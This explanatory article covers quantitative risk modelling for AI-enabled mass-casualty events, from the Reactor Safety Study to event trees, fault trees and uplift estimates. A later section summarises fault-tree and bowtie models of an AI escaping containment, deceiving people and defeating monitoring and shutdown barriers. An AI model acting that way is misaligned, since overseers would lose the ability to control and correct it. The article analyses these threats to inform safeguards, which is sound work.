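# Quantitative risk models of AI-enabled mass-casualty events and their use in choosing safeguards

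## What a quantitative risk model is and why it is applied to AI

A quantitative risk model describes how a harm could occur and assigns a probability or a quantity to each part. An analyst breaks a possible catastrophe into stages, estimates how likely each stage is to succeed and how much harm would follow, and combines the numbers into an estimate of the overall risk. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and the aerospace and chemical industries refined the methods. Researchers now apply them to advanced AI, largely because they worry that an AI system could help someone carry out an attack that kills a great many people.

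The models are meant to inform choices about safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance or size of the harm. An AI company can train its system to refuse dangerous requests. A government can restrict access to materials, pay for earlier detection or prepare a faster medical response. These measures act at different points and on different people, so comparing them requires a common unit, which verbal ratings such as "low" or "serious" do not provide. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, finds that people cannot use such ratings to compare risks consistently, and that the ratings generally leave out dependencies, where one failure makes another more likely.

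### Risk as the answer to three questions

The usual starting point is a definition from two American engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

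R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The definition distinguishes risk, hazard, scenario and harm, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A hazard is only a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. More safeguards reduce the risk, but never to zero. An AI system that can give expert help to a would-be attacker is a hazard. A scenario is one defined route from the hazard to a harm, with a given kind of actor, target and means. The harm is the result, measured in deaths, injuries or money.

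Probability also needs a definition, because there is no long record of events this rare. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They defined the probability scale with an imaginary basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower, and that person can use the same scale for an event that has never happened.

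Many models reduce the list to one number, the expected harm, or harm averaged over outcomes. For deliberate attacks, it equals attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Kaplan and Garrick disliked this shortcut and preferred to call risk "probability and consequence", since multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a common mishap. The table below uses invented numbers to show the information lost by averaging. At most one of the three scenarios happens in any year.

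| Invented scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 60 | 1.11% | 0.6 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.11% | 5 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Expected deaths are 25.6 a year, but no actual year would have that toll. In almost 99 years out of 100 nobody dies, and most of the average comes from scenario C, the least likely. The fourth column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting this total against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve, and they considered the curve itself to be the risk. Paté-Cornell makes the related point that a risk-averse decision-maker gives the extremes more weight than the average does.

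Kaplan and Garrick also dealt with the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added a last entry for all the scenarios the analyst had not thought of, and argued that it should get a probability like any other.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first large test of these ideas to address a publicity problem. A 1957 study had estimated that a severe reactor accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, and the Commission could say only that the probability was "exceedingly low". According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the Commission's leaders hoped that a credible probability would overshadow the earlier study. In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 60 people worked on the new study for three years, at a cost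 of about $4 million. It became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

American commercial reactors of the relevant type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was too short to distinguish one low meltdown rate from another. If the chance of a meltdown were one in 20,000 per reactor per year, 200 reactor-years would produce 0.01 meltdowns on average, so a clean record was likely whether the rate was that high or a hundred times lower.

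Rasmussen's team calculated the figure from smaller events that do happen. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them. With those statistics, the team could use fault trees to estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if no such system ever had, and then use the estimates in the event trees.

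The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It put the uncertainty on its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Even Rasmussen had not expected the number to be so high. Before the detailed work, the accepted figure for a meltdown was around one in a million, according to Wellock. The main contributors were small leaks, human error, and single causes that disable several systems at once. This was also a surprise, because regulators had concentrated on the largest imaginable breakdowns.

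Critics attacked the study, and after misgivings in Congress the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound, although one member doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to justify high confidence in a very low probability. The group could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. This was partly because of sparse data, poor statistics and weak treatment of failures with a common cause. Other errors overstated the risk, since the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident.

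The industry's side disagreed with the group more about the direction of the study's error than about whether there was one. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the group's findings with critiques from the Electric Power Research Institute and concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study was overconfident.

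In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Wellock, the Commission's historian, credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that March. One accident is thin evidence, but it suggests that the study identified sources of danger more reliably than it estimated the overall risk.

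### Why a capability test is not a risk estimate

Reactor analysts had failure rates for pumps. The closest equivalent for AI developers is the capability test, a set of tasks that shows what a system can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at such tests. They regard a test score as an imperfect measure of the hazard, since a single test probably draws on several abilities at once. A risk model should use the score as one of its inputs and produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

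Suppose that a new AI system correctly answers 60% of the questions on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, and that its predecessor answered 40%. To estimate how that gain changes expected deaths, an analyst would have to know how many people attempt an attack each year and what skills they have. The analyst would also need to know whether those people would use this system, get past its refusals and notice when it was wrong, and whether help with written questions carries over to work done by hand. Finally, the analyst would need to know how much harm a successful attack would cause after detection and medical response.

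The same test score can also correspond to very different increases in risk, depending on how often attackers already get through the stage in question without help. Suppose the other stages stay the same. If attackers already get through this one nine times in ten, perfect help makes the whole attempt at most a ninth more likely to succeed. If they get through one time in a hundred and the help raises that to one in ten, the attempt becomes ten times as likely to succeed.

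Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. They argue that estimates made without scenarios miss parts of the risk, and that people need estimates to weigh one option against another.

It is debatable whether the reactor methods transfer to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways their systems fail. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and its possible uses are not bounded. The paper concludes that the classical methods need substantial adaptation and finds no consensus yet on the best current method. Misuse is harder still to model because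 an attacker, unlike a reactor component, can change plans in response to a defence.

### What counts as mass casualties

Any estimate of the chance of a "mass-casualty event" depends on where the line falls, and the sources put it in very different places. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has one of the lowest. Under the Act, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

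- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill, described in a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators halved that number before the bill passed.

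In forecasting studies of biological risk, by contrast, experts estimate the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, a threshold that is 2,000 times California's casualty threshold and includes only deaths. Property damage alone can also meet California's definition, and published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks mostly estimate financial losses.

The choice of death-toll threshold affects which scenarios matter as well as the estimated probability. On the invented figures in the table, the yearly chance of more than 50 deaths is 1.11%, and scenario A accounts for nine-tenths of it. The yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 0.01%, all of it from scenario C, so someone using that threshold would ignore A.

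SB 53 also excludes information that a model gives out if it is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The Act therefore covers the risk that AI adds, which is harder to estimate than the total risk.

### Who asks for risk models

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies and how it uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk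 assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally.

The Act does not require anyone to calculate a probability. It sets a numerical threshold for harm, 50 people or $1 billion, but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as deliberate: companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The state's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027 on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to review the casualty threshold.

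New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI-model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

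The European Union comes closest to asking for a risk model by name. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models, commits signatories to both systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and systemic risk estimation. They are to use "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code doesn't define this phrase, and they find a similar gap in SB 53 and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed around the 2024 summit in Seoul. All of these texts recommend or require some assessment of large-scale risk, but none specifies a method, so two companies could comply fully and still produce results that can't be compared.

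### Two uses of a risk model

People use risk models for two purposes, which need different standards of evidence. The first is to estimate the size of a risk, such as the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with more than 50 casualties. The estimate must be about right to be useful for comparison with a legal or company threshold. The second is to rank safeguards by how much each would lower the risk. A ranking can be correct even if the model's errors make its risk estimate too inaccurate for that comparison.

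If an analyst overstates the number of attempts per year tenfold in every scenario, expected deaths and the calculated benefit of every safeguard are both ten times too high, so the ranking of the safeguards doesn't change. An error in a single scenario can change the ranking. In the invented table, a safeguard that halves the chance of scenario C prevents ten deaths a year on average, while one that halves the chance of B prevents 2.5. If the true chance of C is one in 100,000, the safeguard against C prevents only one death a year on average, and the safeguard against B should have ranked first.

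After the Lewis review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) told its staff that they could use WASH-1400's probabilities to compare alternative designs or requirements, provided they explicitly accounted for the reviewers' criticisms. Staff could not use the study's techniques to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability without adequate data, or make the study's estimates of event probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

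## How event trees and fault trees are built and calculated

The Lewis group criticised the numbers in the Reactor Safety Study but recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use event trees and fault trees more widely. In line with that advice, the NRC published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which was also the text for a staff course. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to study the safety of the launch control system for the Minuteman missile.

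An event tree starts with an initiating event. Each later stage splits into a success branch and a failure branch, and each complete path through the tree is one scenario. For a reactor, each path ends in safe recovery or core damage, according to the NRC's *Event tree* page. In a model of an attack, the initiating event is usually an attempt, and "success" means that the attacker gets through a stage.

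In a fault tree, the harm is called the top event. The analyst writes down its immediate causes and joins them with a gate. An AND gate means all the causes are needed, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at "basic events" that need no further breakdown. Every event in the tree either happens or doesn't.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the 1981 book, cautions that a fault tree covers only one top event and the causes the analyst considers realistic, so it does not model everything that could go wrong. The tree is purely qualitative until someone adds probabilities.

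### One attack drawn both ways

The example below is invented, and so are all its numbers. An attacker has to plan an attack, obtain materials, produce a weapon and release it. There are two routes to the materials, A and B. As an event tree, with the probability of ending at each point in brackets, the attack looks like this:

```
Attempt begins
├─ Planning fails: no harm (0.5)
└─ Planning succeeds
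   ├─ Materials not obtained: no harm (0.405)
   └─ Materials obtained
      ├─ Production fails: no harm (0.09025)
      └─ Production succeeds
         ├─ Release fails: no harm (0.00285)
         └─ Release succeeds: mass casualties (0.0019)
```

This tree has five paths, rather than the 16 that four stages with two outcomes each could produce, because an attempt ends at its first failure. The probabilities of the five paths add up to 1.

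In the fault tree for the same attack, the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of the separate events:

```
Attempt causes mass casualties
└─ AND
   ├─ Planning succeeds (0.5)
   ├─ Materials obtained (0.19)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Route A works (0.1)
   │     └─ Route B works (0.1)
   ├─ Production succeeds (0.05)
   └─ Release succeeds (0.4)
```

Both trees give the same probability of mass casualties, but they are useful for different things. The event tree keeps the stages in order, and its paths can end in different amounts of harm. An analyst could add a branch after release for whether doctors notice the outbreak early, with 4,000 deaths if they do and 16,000 if they don't. If the two were equally likely, a successful attack would cause 10,000 deaths on average. A fault tree has a single top event, so it can't easily show different death tolls. It is better at showing alternatives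 such as the two routes, which would add many near-identical branches to an event tree.

Analysts therefore tend to use event trees and fault trees together, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. In this example, the OR gate for routes A and B gives the probability of 0.19 used in the second stage of the event tree.

### How much detail to include

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide how much of the system to include in the tree and in how much detail. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone on a desk. Someone who can't hear it ring from another room needs to study only the telephone and its surroundings, but someone troubled by static on the line has to look much further out. Nobody needs to analyse the telephone atom by atom. To calculate a failure probability, Vesely and colleagues advise going down to the level of components with usable failure data.

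NASA's handbook warns of "too much detail, too much uncertainty". Splitting one stage into ten substages replaces one uncertain number with ten, and the ten may be harder to estimate. The handbook also suggests leaving an input to an OR gate undeveloped if it is clearly much less likely than the gate's other inputs. It suggests the same for an AND gate with four or more inputs when combinations of far fewer events elsewhere in the tree already lead to the top event.

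These rules don't fit attacks well. "Production" in the invented example could include a dozen separate tasks, and splitting it might show which of them AI could help with. But there is no record of attempts at each task comparable to the failure records engineers have for valves. The pruning rule for AND gates also assumes that a combination of four failures is much rarer than a combination of two. That is sensible for reliable hardware but not for an attacker, who may be good at several of the steps.

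### The AND rule

The rule for a chain of stages follows from the definition of a conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of cases with A in which B also happens:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability of both:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For a third stage C, the analyst treats "A and B" as one event and applies the same formula again, which adds the factor P(C | A and B). For a chain of n stages:

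P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that stage i succeeds, given that every earlier stage has succeeded. The table follows 100,000 attempts through the invented example.

| Stage | Chance of success, given success so far | Attempts still going, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Materials | 0.19 | 9,500 |
| Production | 0.05 | 475 |
| Release | 0.4 | 190 |

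Of the 100,000 attempts, 190 succeed, so the chain has a probability of 0.0019, or about one in 526.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the exact probability of the whole sequence, even if the stages are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. Using an unconditional probability instead can make the result wrong. Suppose that only 1% of all the people who might consider such an attack could manage production, but that 5% of those who have already made a workable plan and found materials could manage it. The right number is 5%, and an analyst who uses 1% will calculate a fifth of the true risk. NASA notes the extreme case in which B happens whenever A does, so the probability of both is P(A), however small P(B) is.

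NASA's remedy is to write the condition into the event's label. In one of its examples, a fuel leak aboard a spacecraft ends in an explosion. The inputs to the AND gate are that a leak occurs, that it is large enough for an explosion "given a leak", and that the fuel explodes given a leak of sufficient size. An expert asked for the probability of "production succeeds, given a workable plan and the materials" is less likely to answer the wrong question than one who sees only "production". The conditions can still leave out something the stages have in common, such as the attacker's skill. This is one reason some analysts prefer Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show such dependence explicitly.

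Since no probability exceeds 1, a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Production is the bottleneck here, meaning the stage with the lowest probability of success, and it limits the whole chain to 0.05 even if every other stage is certain to succeed. Making only planning certain to succeed would double the total from 0.0019 to 0.0038.

### The OR rule

For alternative routes it is easier to start from failure. The attacker fails to get materials only if both routes fail. Route A fails with probability 0.9 and so does route B, and if they are independent, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The attacker therefore gets the materials with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. For any number of independent routes:

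P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Simply adding 0.1 and 0.1 would give 0.2. That counts twice the one case in a hundred in which both routes work.

This formula assumes that the two routes are independent, which the AND rule does not. The general version for two routes is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B | A). If route B works exactly when route A does, perhaps because both depend on the same skill, the probability stays at 0.1. If the two can never both work, the probability is 0.2. The formula also assumes that an attacker whose first route fails will try the other one. An attacker with time for only one attempt has a 0.1 probability of success whichever route they choose.

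Multiplying by the number of attempts and the harm gives the expected deaths. With 2 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success:

2 × 0.0019 × 10,000 = 38 expected deaths a year

The model implies 0.0038 successful attacks a year, or about one every 263 years. The OR rule also gives the chance of at least one success over a longer period, because each attempt is another route to the same harm. If the 20 attempts in ten years are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9981²⁰, or about 3.7%.

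The result depends heavily on how routes A and B are assumed to be related. Expected deaths are 20 a year if the routes always succeed or fail together, and 40 if they can't both succeed.

### Minimal cut sets

A large fault tree is hard to read, so analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if it stops being enough when any one of the events is taken away. The invented tree has two:

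- planning succeeds, route A works, production succeeds, release succeeds;
- planning succeeds, route B works, production succeeds, release succeeds.

This uses the same algebra as multiplying out brackets, so "planning AND (A OR B)" is equivalent to "(planning AND A) OR (planning AND B)". NASA concludes that no problem has a single correct fault tree. Two trees that look different are logically the same model if they have the same minimal cut sets.

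Cut sets also simplify the arithmetic. Each of the two has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.001. Adding them gives 0.002, slightly above the exact 0.0019, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both routes work. NASA recommends this approximation for small probabilities and considers it accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1. The approximation always overstates the risk, so engineers regard it as conservative.

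Attack models can violate that rule of thumb even when their cut sets have small probabilities. Suppose that routes A and B each work with probability 0.9. Each cut set then has a probability of only 0.009, which seems small enough to add. But the sum is 0.018, nearly twice the exact answer of 0.0099, because the two cut sets share three of their four events and the remaining event in each is very likely. Software can avoid this error by calculating the exact probability. NASA's handbook describes one way to do this, the binary decision diagram, which splits the outcomes into paths that can't overlap.

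The list of cut sets may be more useful than the total for choosing safeguards. To rule out the attack, a defender has to break every cut set. Blocking any one of planning, production or release would do that, since each appears in both sets. Blocking route A leaves the other set intact, with a probability of 0.001 and 20 expected deaths a year, even if the attacker was not already inclined towards route B. NASA calls the mirror image of a fault tree a success tree. It shows the combinations of conditions that would guarantee that the top event does not happen.

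An event that appears in several places must also have the same name in each. For example, two pumps might run on one power supply that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the analyst labels the failure "power to pump 1 lost" under one pump and "power to pump 2 lost" under the other, the software treats them as two separate failures and calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both pumps this way, when the actual chance is 1 in 100.

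### A six-stage biological chain

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to biological misuse in its search for capability thresholds that several AI companies could share. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. The paper adapted OpenAI's five-stage breakdown into six stages: planning, acquisition of materials, two stages of technical work, release, and evasion of detection and other controls. It measured risk as the expected number of casualties.

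In the model, the six stages form an AND chain. Acquisition and release are OR gates within it, because an attacker may have several ways to get through each. The other four stages are single steps with no substitute.

Analysts commonly simplify the calculation by writing every stage as one small number. If that number is the chance of success by a single route, the calculation leaves out every attacker who would have succeeded by another. In the invented example, leaving out route B cuts the expected deaths from 38 to 20. The error grows when it affects two stages. Suppose that acquisition and release each had three independent routes with a probability of 0.1. Each stage would then succeed with probability 0.271, and the two together with probability 0.073. An analyst who wrote 0.1 for each stage would get 0.01, about a seventh of the right answer.

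This criticism applies only to estimates that cover a single route. An expert who estimates the chance of obtaining materials "by any means" has already combined the routes, at least roughly, so adding an OR gate would count the alternatives twice. Anterola and colleagues also say that experts dispute whether acquisition and release have enough alternatives to justify OR gates, and that the answer probably depends on the attacker. A well-equipped team might have several workable options at a stage where a novice has one.

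The paper lists screening as a barrier to acquisition and also includes getting past it in the sixth stage, evasion. If an expert allows for the same screening in both estimates, the product includes it twice and the risk comes out too low. The AND rule prevents this only if the evasion estimate is conditional on success in the earlier stages, so that it covers only the controls the attacker has not yet passed. An AND gate here also implies that an attack does no harm unless the attacker evades the controls. But early detection of an outbreak would often reduce casualties without preventing them all, and an event tree with a different toll on each branch would represent that better.

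The paper gives the chain a structure but hardly any numbers. It has no values for attacks per year or casualties per attack, and it reports finding no published set of stage-by-stage estimates good enough to fill in the rest. It attributes this to the rarity of sophisticated biological attacks, which means nobody can check an estimate against outcomes. The paper's conclusions come from the shape of the tree. AI help with the stages that mainly require information may hardly change the total risk while the stages that require materials and practical skill remain bottlenecks. The paper considers this reassurance temporary because automation may weaken those bottlenecks. The OR gates also make the reassurance weaker than a plain chain would suggest.

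For a cyberattack, the same paper does multiply the probabilities of every stage in the chain, using values from a study of ransomware, and gets 0.084. Varying two of those probabilities over plausible ranges moves the result between about 0.05 and 0.12. The paper calls even this figure a placeholder, because the intrusion it models differs from ransomware in kind and in which stages are difficult.

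### Trees in which the AI system causes the harm

In a misuse model, a person carries out the attack and AI changes the probabilities along the way. Some analysts have drawn trees in which the AI system itself is the source of the harm. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for the case in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions, joined by AND, must all hold:

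- such self-improvement to superintelligence is possible;
- people create an AI system that can begin it;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the system safe goals fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

OR gates appear further down the tree. For example, people might create the first self-improving system by a new design, by copying the workings of a human brain in software, or in some other way. The brain-copying branch has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the brain. Many branches include an "other" box for unidentified possibilities, much like the last entry that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios.

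Barrett and Baum also used an influence diagram to connect possible safeguards, such as boards that review risky research, to events in the tree. Each arrow from a safeguard to an event stands for a separate effect that an analyst could estimate. Research on safe goals has 30 arrows of its own, because it might help against some kinds of failure much more than others.

Each event in the model is either true or false, with no probability assigned. The numbers were left to later work because so many of them were highly uncertain. Some of the conditions would also be hard to estimate with the methods used for pumps. For example, "self-improvement to superintelligence is possible" is either true for every project or false for every project, so it has no success rate to measure, and a probability for it could only express a degree of confidence.

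Barrett and Baum marked some gates in the tree "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to draw. For example, people could build safety measures into an AI system before it starts improving itself, or guide its goals during the process. If either approach is sufficient for safety, the top event occurs only if both fail, which is an AND gate. If safety requires both, one failure is enough to cause the top event, which is an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggested that an analyst could calculate the tree with each version and assign each version a probability.

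The choice of gate can greatly change the result. One of the uncertain gates has four inputs, each a type of measure built in beforehand. If each measure fails independently with an invented probability of 0.3, the probability of overall failure is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, with an AND gate and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with an OR gate. No refinement of the 0.3 estimate would resolve a difference that large, so research on how the measures depend on each other would be more useful here than better probabilities.

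A preprint posted in June 2026 calculates a probability for a similar event, the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which puts the harmful event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The left side has six threats, including recursive self-improvement, deception by the AI system and malicious misuse. Barriers such as testing, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms stand between each threat and the central event. The right side has six consequences, with further barriers that might limit them.

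For each threat, the calculation multiplies the probability that it arises by the probability that every barrier fails. Recursive self-improvement is assigned a probability of 0.15, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45, so that path contributes 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 1.6%. The contributions of the six paths are added to give a total. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges gives a median total of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

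Adding the paths' probabilities treats the threats as mutually exclusive, although an AI system could improve itself and deceive people at the same time. This has little effect on the total. With the preprint's central values, the sum is 12.4%, and the OR rule for independent threats gives 11.8%. Assuming that the barriers are independent matters far more. If one weakness defeated all three barriers against self-improvement, the probability that they all fail could be as high as 0.4, and that path would contribute 6% instead of 1.6%.

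The narrow interval is also hard to believe. The model uses some barriers against several threats. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power, for example, each appear on three paths. But the model labels them separately on each path and draws a separate random value for each. If alignment techniques turn out worse than expected, they should be worse on all three paths. In the simulation, good draws on one path tend to offset bad draws on another, which makes the total look more certain than the inputs allow. The inputs come from surveys and earlier writing on AI risk, and for many of the barriers, according to the preprint's notes, no source states the number directly.

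The numbers on the right side are more problematic. The preprint rates the severity of each consequence on a ten-point scale and reports an expected severity of 1.85 if control is lost, which it presents as a sign that the later barriers work well. But its stated formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, and gives about 1.8 with the central values. Without the 12.8%, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the calculation adds up six consequences that can occur together. The low score therefore seems to reflect the modest probability of losing control more than the strength of the later barriers. A severity score also has no unit, so an analyst can't convert it into expected deaths or compare it with a legal threshold of 50 casualties.

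## Baseline risk and the risk that AI adds

A tree gives the probability of harm under one set of conditions. To find out how much an AI capability adds, an analyst has to calculate the risk twice, once without the capability and once with it. The risk without it is the baseline risk, the risk with it is the absolute risk, and the difference is the marginal risk. "Uplift" is a looser term for the increase that access to AI causes in an actor's chance of success or in the overall risk.

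People state uplift both as a ratio and as a difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. Suppose AI raises one risk from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, and another from 10% to 15%. The first rises tenfold and the second by only half, but the absolute increase in the second is more than 5,000 times as large.

"Without AI" also needs a definition. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of little or no AI use. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes a trial whose comparison group could use the internet and AI systems about as good as the best of 2023. A developer could also compare a new system with the AI already available to everyone, but then the baseline rises after every release. If five successive systems each raised the risk by 20% over their predecessor, no single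 increase would look alarming, but the risk would end up at about 2.5 times its starting level.

### Where AI can enter a model

Murray and colleagues split the risk from misuse into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. AI could change any of them. It could make an attack look feasible to people who would not otherwise have considered one, or save enough labour that each person could try more often. It could also help with a difficult stage of the attack, or make a successful attack more harmful.

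The table applies this to the invented attack from the previous section, which had two attempts a year and 38 expected deaths. It assumes the two attempts come from four people who each try once every two years. The changes in the table are also invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
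| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 2 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected deaths per year | 38 | 150 | 4 |

Although no factor more than doubles, total expected deaths roughly quadruple. The marginal risk is 112 expected deaths a year. An analyst who measured only the change in the chance of success would calculate 76 deaths in total and a marginal risk of 38, missing about two-thirds of the risk that AI added.

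The calculation also assumes that the two newcomers are as capable as the original four. People who need AI to consider an attack are probably less skilled. If their attempts succeeded a tenth as often, the total would be 105 deaths rather than 150. This is a good reason to calculate the risk from each group of actors separately.

### A six-step method

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, set out a general procedure for building such models:

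1. **Choose the scenarios.** The analyst combines types of actor, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 possible combinations, which the team narrowed down by looking at past attacks, plausibility and where AI seemed likely to help most.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** The analyst starts from the four factors and splits the chance of success into stages that an expert could estimate.
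3. **Estimate the baseline.** Historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies supply the numbers where they can.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are mostly benchmarks, meaning standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on any AI system. Trials with human participants are more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date. There are too few reports of real incidents to use.
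5. **Estimate the uplift.** For each parameter, experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimate what the parameter would be if a given task were the hardest one that the AI could reliably solve.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation produces a range for the total risk, which can support a statement such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year".

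In the fifth step, the analyst draws a curve through the five estimates to convert a benchmark score into a quantity such as the probability of getting through a particular stage. A capability test alone does not provide this conversion. When a new AI system appears, the analyst can read its effect off the curve instead of starting again.

The conversion still depends on judgement, because experts have to infer what else an AI could do if it reliably solved a given task. The team also assigns only one benchmark to each parameter. That benchmark must be hard enough to distinguish the leading systems, which it no longer does once they solve nearly everything in it.

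To save effort, the team does not estimate uplift for stages where the baseline chance of success is above 85%, because even perfect help there would raise total risk by less than 18%.

So far the team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, measuring harm in dollars. It expects the method to work for biological weapons too, since those scenarios also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

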